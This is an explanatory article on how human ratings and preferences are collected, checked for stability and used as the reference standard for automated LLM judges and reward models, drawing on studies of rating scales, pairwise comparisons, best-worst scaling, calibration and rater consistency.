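# Human preferences as the reference standard for automated judges and reward models

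## What a human reference standard is and why judges need one

An automated judge is a language model that rates an AI system's output, or picks the better of two outputs, in place of a person. Developers use judges because human rating is slow and expensive, while a judge can grade thousands of chatbot answers in hours. A reward model, which developers train on records of human choices, assigns a single number to a prompt and its answer. Developers use that number to select the best of several answers, or to train another model to produce higher-scoring answers.

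Automated judges and reward models rate qualities such as helpfulness, relevance or tone. Most of these qualities have no answer key, so the scores can only be checked against what people prefer. A human reference standard is a target that evaluators build from human judgements by a stated method and use to fit or check a judge or reward model.

### What a judge and a reward model produce

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. The judge, GPT-4, was then OpenAI's strongest model. It was given a conversation in which a user asked for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond buying affects daily life, along with two chatbots' answers. The first chatbot kept repeating that the money supply would increase, while the second described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4's short written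 assessment described the first answer as repetitive and the second as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed".

The winning answer wrongly warns that bond buying may push mortgage rates up, when stronger demand for bonds normally pushes interest rates down. GPT-4 still described the answer as accurate. Most readers would probably choose it despite the error, because a preference is a judgment of the whole answer and the other answer is useless.

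A reward model outputs a score without an explanation. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten openly available reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One small model gave "LOVE" 4.562, "bliss" 3.922 and "pathologist" −9.250. Nobody can look up whether 4.562 is right. The scores also have no natural zero. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual training method uses only the difference between the scores of a chosen and a rejected answer, so adding the same constant to every score would change no prediction. A reward model is therefore "not an absolute measurement device", as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

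A judge can score one output on its own or compare two. Comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so six chatbots make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time.

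Scoring avoids both problems but loses detail. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve models grade single answers and checked whether the answer that GPT-4 preferred scored higher. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as successes raised the figure to 92.6%, so more than four in ten pairs were tied. Reward models combine the two approaches by learning from comparisons and then scoring outputs one at a time.

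### Why helpfulness has no answer key

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat couplets about a fish that finds wonders in a small bowl. The other played on the three-second memory that goldfish supposedly have. The only way to decide which poem is better is to ask readers, whereas a question about who is president of the United States has a right answer, and a program can test computer code or check a sum.

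Judging helpfulness is more like judging poems than checking a sum. Helpfulness combines accuracy, relevance, depth and clarity, and two people who weigh these differently will reach different verdicts without either being wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. For example, raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the cultural setting. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

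Unlike ground truth, preference data depend on who is judging and under what conditions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgements that people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure. A human reference standard is therefore the answer that a certain population gives to a certain question under a certain procedure. The standard has to specify all three, because changing any of them produces a different target.

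The target population is the group whose preferences the reference is meant to represent. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of all users of a chatbot in one region, women over 45, and licensed radiologists. Reward models also have a target population, even if nobody chose it deliberately. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a higher reward score as a higher chance that the raters behind the training data would prefer the answer. That score may be a poor predictor of what users with other tastes prefer.

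The same readers of the bond example could easily choose one answer when asked which is more helpful and the other when asked which is more accurate. Wording can also affect their choice when the question is meant to measure the same quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the further concern that people have no settled opinion on some content and answer only because someone asked. If a judge reproduces such answers, its high agreement with people doesn't show that it has captured their preferences.

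The way a form collects labels can change the result even when raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose 100 people read a comment. Thirty think "toxic" is the only defensible label, forty think "not toxic" is, and thirty find both reasonable. If the form lets them tick every label they find reasonable, 60 tick "toxic". If it forces a single choice, and a third of the undecided pick "toxic", only 40 choose it. A moderation rule with a cut-off at one half would remove the comment in the first case and keep it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by using five commercial language models to judge toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for such effects.

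*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues, roughly, that human ratings are too weak to serve as a standard, because annotators often disagree, the resulting "ground truth" is noisy, and judges that learn from it inherit its biases. The criticism is fair, but the obvious substitutes for people do worse, so it is mainly a reason to measure the noise.

One substitute for comparing a judge with human ratings is to check whether it agrees with itself. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), a small open model, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average scores of nine human raters, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967, which is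 unusually high, so noise in the human ratings can hardly explain the model's low correlation with them.

Checking one model against another is no safer. Christian and colleagues found large differences between reward models with similar training objectives, and comparing the models does not show which is closest to human preferences. Larger and newer judges still need to be checked against people. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that even state-of-the-art judges deviate systematically from people. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) gives examples from long answers with sources, where a judge's choices can depend on superficial features such as answer length or a citation's year.

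### Ranking, score scale or distribution of opinion

The reference can take one of three forms, and the right one depends on how evaluators will use the judge. One form is a ranking, in which people might put answer A first, B second and C last for the same prompt. A ranking is enough for picking the best of several drafts or ordering chatbots on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether A is good or how much worse C is than B.

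A developer can answer those questions with a score scale. If A, B and C have average ratings of 4.3, 4.2 and 1.6 out of 5, then A and B are nearly equal and C is a failure. The developer needs scores like these to release only answers above 4, or to check whether quality has slipped since last month.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts, five for each of three categories, to assess 150 Chinese paintings both by rating each one from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The comparisons gave more consistent rankings, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for the ratings. Kendall's W measures agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. But only the ratings could place landscapes and figure paintings on one scale, because the experts never compared a painting from one category with a painting from the other. Zhao, Lin and colleagues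 describe the result as a scale that these experts agree on and do not claim it is universal.

The third form, a distribution of opinion, records the share of people who gave each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that a good judge should recognise the difference between a 50/50 split and an 80/20 one. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people agree, so nobody can recover the shares from it. For example, a platform may want to remove any comment that at least 30% of its users would find toxic. If 45% find a comment toxic, the majority label is "not toxic" and the comment stays up despite the rule. Anyone who needs a majority label can still work it out from the shares.

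### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers use "calibrated" for two different properties, often without saying which they mean. In the first sense, a judge is calibrated when its scores match the scores that people give. The LLaMA judge in Tiwari's experiment was not, because its scores averaged 23 points higher than the human ones. Girrbach and colleagues use the word in a related way when they call single-answer ratings poorly calibrated because the ratings bunch near the top of the scale. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct the LLaMA judge's average but leave the correlation of 0.275 unchanged.

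In the second sense, a judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The judge reports the probability p that a randomly drawn person from the target population would prefer answer B to answer A. Li and colleagues write the condition as E[Y | p = c] = c, where Y is 1 if the person prefers B and 0 otherwise. For example, among all pairs for which the judge reports 0.8, people should prefer B in about 80%.

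A judge can meet this condition and still be useless. If people prefer B in 60% of all pairs, a judge that reports 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one pair from another. A correct probability that B beats A also doesn't show whether either answer is good, which is what the first sense concerns. The population matters here as well. To get enough labels for their experiments, Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, answering under randomly assigned personas, so their results show only that a judge can learn to match a simulated distribution.

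### From psychology to language models

The methods for turning comparisons into scores are much older than reward models. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) traces them to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how to use many comparisons to place items on a single scale. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model that most reward models still use. In it, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

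Engineers, meanwhile, asked people for scores directly. Telephone companies averaged listeners' ratings of speech quality into a "mean opinion score", and researchers did much the same for images. But scores from different rating sessions may not be comparable. The ratings in LIVE, a well-known image collection, came from seven sessions, each with a single type of distortion, such as blur or noise, and the sessions' scales did not line up. The researchers had to have people rate some of the images again to put all the scores on a common scale.

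Systematic checks of language-model judges against human votes began in 2023 with Zheng and colleagues. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. The result greatly helped judges gain acceptance and made human agreement the benchmark, but it does not automatically apply to other material. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Developers have since used judges in fields such as health, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns a dental hygiene chatbot, notes that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise.

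Evaluators first decide whose preferences count and ask a sample of those people for ratings, pairwise preferences, or both. They check whether the answers are stable, for instance by repeating some of the questions. They then use a statistical model to combine the answers into a ranking, a set of scores or a set of shares. If they need a score scale, they use a few items with agreed values to fix its zero and its unit. Only then can they compare the judge's rankings, score levels and averages with the reference and decide whether the judge may stand in for a human rater. If it falls short, they can train it on the reference, as developers do with reward models. Or they can leave the judge as it is and use a small sample of outputs scored by both people and the judge, first to adjust its individual scores and then to correct the averages and win rates computed from those scores.

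## Asking people for ratings and preferences

Evaluators can ask a person to rate one answer, choose between two, pick the best and worst of four, rank a whole set, or tick every label that seems reasonable. Each format loses different information, and people's judgments in one format can contradict their judgments in another.

### Numeric ratings

In the usual rating task, the rater sees a prompt with a single answer and picks a number. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate a small language model's answers from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement. A single whole number per answer doesn't show which quality the rater cared about most, or whether a 5 was nearly a 6. About 80% of the ratings were above 4 and many were 7s, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones.

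People also use rating scales differently. Among the 15 experts who assessed Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, one expert's average rating was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of each expert's ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Each panel of five rated a different category of painting, which may explain some of the variation, but probably not a range that wide. The experts differed this much even though they had studied reference paintings for the score levels and could look at them again while rating.

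Evaluators usually average the ratings of each system's outputs and rank systems by the averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object that averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although nobody can verify that raters see the steps that way. They also prove that averaging can reverse a preference even when the steps are equal.

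Suppose a reader's opinion of a story can fall anywhere from 0 to 5, and the reader rounds it up to a whole number to fill in the form. System X writes two stories that the reader would place at exactly 3.0. System Y writes one at 2.1 and one at 3.1. The reader likes X's stories better on average, by 3.0 to 2.6. But X's ratings are 3 and 3 while Y's are 3 and 4, so Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.0. In general, the order flips when rounding favours the worse system by more than the true difference in average quality. Here rounding adds 0.9 to Y's average and nothing to X's, and the true difference is only 0.4. Rounding up never adds a full point, so the order can flip only when the true averages are less than a point apart. This is common because most new systems are only slightly better than the ones they replace.

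Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend a continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100. This removes the rounding, but raters may still use the scale differently. One person may score everything between 0 and 10, and another between 90 and 100. They cite a proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier that averaging across people is valid if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score for each. Evaluators of machine translation can come close to this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation. Stories and chat have no such endpoints because good outputs can differ too much from one another.

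WMT, a machine translation competition, adopted a 0-to-100 scale in 2017, after a trial in which ratings on that scale ranked systems much as comparisons did. But finer scales may not help. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, warn that a fine scale may overwhelm raters and make them less consistent. Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, cite an experiment with personality questionnaires in which offering more than six response options generally did not improve precision. A slider prevents the reversal in the example only if the reader can tell a 42 from a 52.

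### Pairwise preferences

In a pairwise task, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The rater doesn't need to decide what a 4 means on a rating scale, so differences in how people use numbers no longer matter. But the choice doesn't show how good the winner is or how much better it is than the other answer.

If the form has no tie option, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess is recorded the same way as a firm preference. A tie option avoids this, but people differ in how readily they use it. In the painting study, one expert never chose "tie" and another chose it for 25.7% of pairs. Experts who used it more agreed less with their panel, which led Zhao and colleagues to suspect that frequent ties were hiding real differences in quality. Ties can also reduce the amount of training data. Bansal and colleagues removed every pair marked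 "equal" before training a reward model on comparisons, because the usual training method needs a winner and a loser.

Win rates can also mislead. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may reject a system that wins most of its comparisons if it sometimes fails badly. Few clinics would want a medical chatbot that wins 60 of 100 comparisons because its wording is slightly clearer but gives dangerous advice in five of the other 40.

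### The same experts using both methods

Most comparisons of ratings and preferences also involve different raters or items. Zhao and colleagues kept both the same. Each panel of five experts rated its 50 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, for a total of 3,750 ratings. After a two-day break, the experts compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed, and gave 45,900 preferences covering 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category.

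Zhao and colleagues then turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings. They sorted the paintings by score for the ratings and used Elo for the preferences. Elo is a method from chess that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each comparison.

To calculate Kendall's W, the 0-to-1 measure of agreement between rankings, one adds up the five ranks that each painting received. If all the experts agree, the totals run from 5 for the best painting to 250 for the worst. If their rankings have nothing in common, most totals lie near the average of 127.5. The formula is

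W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of experts, n is the number of paintings, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total.

Preferences did better than ratings on W and three other checks. The figures are averages over the 15 combinations of category and quality, except for the check on trios, which covers only overall quality.

| Check | Preferences | Ratings |
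|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W among the five experts | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Rank correlation between two parts of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Share of good, medium and poor trios in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of pairs that one expert orders as the whole panel does | 0.787 | 0.694 |

The advantage in W appeared in 14 of the 15 combinations. In a related breakdown, the advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, where the scoring guide leaves the most to judgement, and smallest for colour.

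The amount of data could explain part of this. Each expert rated a painting's colour once but compared it with other paintings about 24 times, and averaging reduces noise. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences on the same 612 pairs, counting a 4 against a 3 as a win and equal scores as a tie. On individual pairs, all five experts agreed 42.4% of the time when they compared the paintings directly and 28.7% of the time when the preferences came from their ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. Averaging therefore can't be the whole explanation, although some of the remaining gap may come from the coarse rating scale, which turns small differences into ties for some experts and not for others.

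Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of experts. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's ranking, compared with 0.791 for a ranking from one expert's ratings. With three experts, the correlations were 0.947 for comparisons and 0.910 for ratings.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, however, while the ratings took 7. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether 15 times as many ratings would have worked as well as the comparisons. The experts also did all their ratings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. The experiment is good evidence for using preferences when the ranking matters and experts have the time, but weaker evidence about which method ranks better for the same amount of expert time. Ratings are also still needed to place different categories on one scale, so Zhao and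 colleagues went on to combine the two methods.

### When ratings and preferences conflict

Ratings and preferences often disagreed in the study by Bansal and colleagues. People rated single answers and, in a separate task, compared pairs of the same answers. If answer A had a 5 and answer B a 4, the ratings implied that A was better. Across 500 comparisons, the preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice 58% of the time.

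That number overstates how often people contradict themselves, because it counts every case in which one method gave a tie and the other a winner. With three possible outcomes, even random answers would match about a third of the time if all three were equally common. People also disagreed with one another on the comparisons alone. A fourth rater matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". The conflicts were concentrated among pairs of similar quality, where a small change of opinion can change the result.

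Some of the conflict seems to come from the task itself. Bansal and colleagues found cases in which raters gave higher scores to highly detailed answers but preferred the more accurate answer when they saw two together. A second answer gives raters something to check the first against, which can expose its mistakes.

Whether people gave ratings or comparisons affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of several answers. When people compared the selected answers, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who saw only the first result would choose comparisons for training, even though the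 second shows almost no difference.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that the same people's ratings and preferences conflicted. They had 90 crowdworkers read five stories each from a human writer and four sizes of the language model GPT-3. The workers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that one writer was better than another. Earlier research suggested five results: each larger model should beat the next smaller one, the human should beat the smallest model, and the human and the largest model should be about equal. The probability estimates matched all five results, but the ratings matched only two. The ratings put the human writer significantly below the largest model, by 0.389 points.

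The result casts doubt on averaged five-point ratings, provided the expected order is right. It doesn't test the recommendation to use a slider, because the workers never rated the stories on one. The probability question also differs from a rating because it leaves each reader to decide how much one terrible story should count against four good ones.

Wolfert and Kucherenko found much less conflict between ratings and comparisons. Each of their 130 participants chose the more human-like of two videos of a gesturing animated character, with "equal" allowed, and also rated videos from 1 to 5. The two methods ranked the videos similarly, though participants were slightly faster and agreed more with one another when making comparisons. These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues, because Wolfert and Kucherenko correlated scores averaged over at least 12 people per video,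 and averages can correlate well even when many individual judgements conflict. Either method is probably adequate for ranking a few systems, but the choice matters more when training a judge on single labels.

### Strength of preference

Neither a choice between two answers nor the probability of preferring one shows how much better it is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that can take a safe action with a mediocre result or a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. The risk may be worth taking if people strongly prefer the good result to the mediocre one, but the safe action is better if they prefer it only slightly. Knowing how strong preferences are also helps to predict comparisons that nobody has made. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they should prefer B to C.

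The simplest way to measure how strong a preference is is to ask people directly, for example by offering "slightly better" and "much better" as options. But this takes more effort, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that people have trouble judging the strength of their own preferences. One person's "much better" may also be another's "slightly better", a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid.

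Researchers can also infer the strength of a preference from response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. But some people are quick at everything, and long answers take longer to read, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within similar groups, such as the choices of a single rater. Their method sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to predict larger score differences for the faster choices. In simulations, it did as well as a standard reward model while using only 61% to 83% as much data. The response times in those tests came from mathematical models of human choice, so the saving with real raters could be smaller.

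Agreement among raters may also indicate how strong a preference is, and Kaufmann and colleagues used it this way in their experiments with language models. But it can mislead, because raters may all prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake even if none of them cares much about the difference.

### Best-worst choice and full rankings

Comparing every pair soon takes too many questions, and best-worst choice gets more comparisons from each one. The rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. With two choices, the rater has settled five of the six possible pairs, all but B and C.

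The score for an item is a simple count:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / number of appearances.

In best-worst scaling, an item that appears in eight sets and is chosen as best in five and worst in one scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (Haider, Perschl and Rehbein, 2025) used this design to order 1,000 short descriptions of how abundant animals were in nineteenth-century Bavaria. Each description appeared eight times, so it could receive any of 17 scores. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that 1.5 to 2 sets per item are enough for reliable results. By that rule, 100 answers would need 150 to 200 sets, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons.

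Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst choice with ratings on 3,207 English words and short phrases, which crowdworkers judged for how positive or negative they were. Each method used about 64,000 responses. The researchers repeatedly split the responses into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for difficult items, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17.

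Best-worst choice also needed only 30% as many responses as ratings did to reach 0.95. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a judgement of four items as one response, the same as a rating of one item. At three best-worst responses per term, people read 12 terms for every 10 they read to give the corresponding ratings. This extra reading hardly matters when the items are single words, but with four long chatbot answers, reading would take up most of the rater's time and the saving could disappear.

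Picking a best and a worst isn't always easy either. Haider and colleagues had seven people judge sets of four descriptions. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged about 0.6 for both the best and the worst choices, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores are also relative to the collection, so the least bad answer can still score 1 even if every answer is bad.

In a full ranking, the rater puts all the items in order. Ranking four items shows which one the rater prefers in each of the six possible pairs, and ranking ten items does the same for 45 pairs. A ranking doesn't show how much better one item is than the next, and without a tie option the rater has to order items that seem equally good.

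Rankings also hide contradictions, because a ranking can't contain a cycle and an unsure rater's ranking looks as consistent as anyone else's. A person who compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the evaluator can count these cycles as a sign of careless or difficult judgements. In the painting study, cycles made up 0.10% to 4.47% of trios, depending on the expert.

### Selecting every reasonable answer

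All these methods make raters commit to one answer, which can change the result, as in the earlier example of a possibly toxic comment. Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice. They use the term "response set" for all the options a rater finds reasonable. For a yes/no question, the response set can be only "yes", only "no", or both.

Their model explains the answers on a forced-choice form in three steps. Each rater has a stable set of acceptable answers, which the rater would give consistently when paying full attention. Errors change some of these sets. Raters who still have two options in mind then have to pick one. In symbols,

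O = F(Eθ*),

where θ* gives the share of raters with each stable set, E gives the probabilities of error, F gives the probability of choosing each option from a given set, and O gives the shares that appear in the data.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's answer is relevant. Forty accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no", and 30 find both reasonable. If one in ten of the people who accept only one answer ticks the wrong box, four move from "yes" to "no" and three move the other way, leaving 39 for "yes" and 31 for "no". If the people who find both reasonable are cautious and choose "no" 80% of the time, they add 24 to "no" and 6 to "yes". The form then shows 45 for "yes" and 55 for "no", although 70 of the 100 people consider "yes" reasonable.

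Nobody can tell from the 45 and 55 alone how many raters made errors or found both answers reasonable. The result would be the same with no errors or undecided raters if 45 people accepted only "yes" and 55 accepted only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the form has an option for every possible set. For a yes/no question, that means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

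This matters for choosing a judge because language models resolve the same uncertainty differently. In the latest version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues extended the test from toxicity alone to 11 tasks and from five judges to eight. They asked each judge for both forced choices and response sets, and estimated how often a judge that had chosen the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this share ranged from about 10% to 53% across judges. In the relevance example, it is 24 out of 55, or 44%.

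Two judges can give similar forced choices that reflect different judgments. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first by one measure based on forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate had 28 percentage points more error. The choice of form didn't matter on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the same judge came out best either way.

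The human data behind these results are partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what proportion of people would have accepted the other option, and they tried values in the range they had found for the judges. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until that proportion reached about 20% to 30%. Whether real raters exceed that level probably depends on the question. The model also assumes that everyone with the same response set is equally likely to make a mistake or to choose "no", which may not hold for a mixed group of users.

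Evaluators who already have forced-choice data don't need to start again. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items was enough to estimate how raters choose when they find several options reasonable. Using that estimate to correct the forced-choice data worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. Response sets take more effort because raters have to consider each option separately. They also don't show which of two acceptable labels a person would rather see, so an evaluator who needs to know that has to ask for a single choice as well.

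## Checking that the ratings are stable enough to serve as a reference

Suppose 70 of 100 people chose answer B and 30 chose answer A. Some of the 30 may have clicked without reading, misunderstood the question, or had no preference and picked A because the form required a choice. Others may want something different from an answer than the majority does. A 70/30 reference counts all of them as preferring A. Before relying on the split, evaluators need to know how much it would change if they asked again.

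### Four causes of disagreement

Evaluators want to remove the noise that carelessness and unclear questions produce, but they should keep disagreement that comes from differences in values, because the reference is meant to represent the people who hold those values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes this distinction between noise and signal, and *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects more than one plausible view.

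The fourth cause is that the rater has no preference, an idea that comes from research on public opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Many people who answered the same political questions twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. They seem to have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

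The remedy for low agreement depends on the cause. Retraining raters helps if they ignored the instructions, but vague instructions need rewriting, or the next group of raters will disagree just as much. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on rating projects. They cite a study in which managers treated all low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of raters.

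Carelessness is probably not the main cause of disagreement about chatbot answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why, and often found more than one reason. The length of the answers played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and a vague prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. But raters can be careless even when there is a good reason to disagree, so evaluators have to test the raters to find out whether they were.

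| Cause | Test | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Repeat easy items and include pairs of identical answers | The rater reverses a clear verdict or prefers one of two identical texts |
| Unclear question | Reword the question, compare groups and interview raters | Answers change with the wording, or groups understand a word differently |
| Different values | Repeat items and compare groups | Raters repeat their own answers but disagree with one another |
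| No preference | Repeat difficult items and reverse the order of the answers | Answers change or follow position, while easy items stay stable |

Repeating items can't detect every unclear question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will repeat their own answers next week, so the two look like people with different values. Evaluators can look for such cases by matching people from two groups who give similar ratings overall and checking whether they rate a particular item differently, a pattern psychologists call differential item functioning. Interviews can then show whether the groups read the question differently or care about different things. The two causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that people from different backgrounds may interpret the same ambiguous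 text in systematically different ways.

### Asking the same people again

Few researchers ask raters the same question twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive report whether raters gave the same answers later. Public datasets often make it impossible to check even whether different raters agree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major preference datasets contain either one rater's label or a single consensus label for each pair.

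*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception because it had some participants judge the same answers twice. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Ten people returned after three days and judged a total of 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Stronger preferences should be more stable, but with only 46 and 29 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. Some people who changed their judgment may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

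Annotators are more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. The annotators also gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical answers, which shows they were paying attention. People probably find it easier to judge similarity than to decide which answer they prefer.

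Reversing the order of the options matters because people without a preference may all choose by position. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Checking agreement between raters would not have exposed this bias, because the raters shared it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey respondents may favour either the first or the last option, depending on the task.

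Wu also ran an experiment in which 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Wu secretly swapped the answers four times per person, so that the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. The participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu concludes that the way people are asked shapes the preferences they report. The experiment is limited evidence that people lack real preferences, because the page showed only one answer and a person can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts without remembering which was which. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Showing both answers again would have tested the preference more directly.

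It is cheap to check whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. But with 20 repeats, a rater who gives the same answer 70% of the time could easily score 60% or 80%, so the check can identify only very unreliable raters.

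### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies in conversations. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people each rated the harm of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

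By this measure, 19.9% of 683 PRISM pairs and 35.7% of 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included, and it was 54.9% in a robustness check covering about 44,000 pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of these differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one of the four, for example, one prompt was about children under 12 and the other about teenagers.

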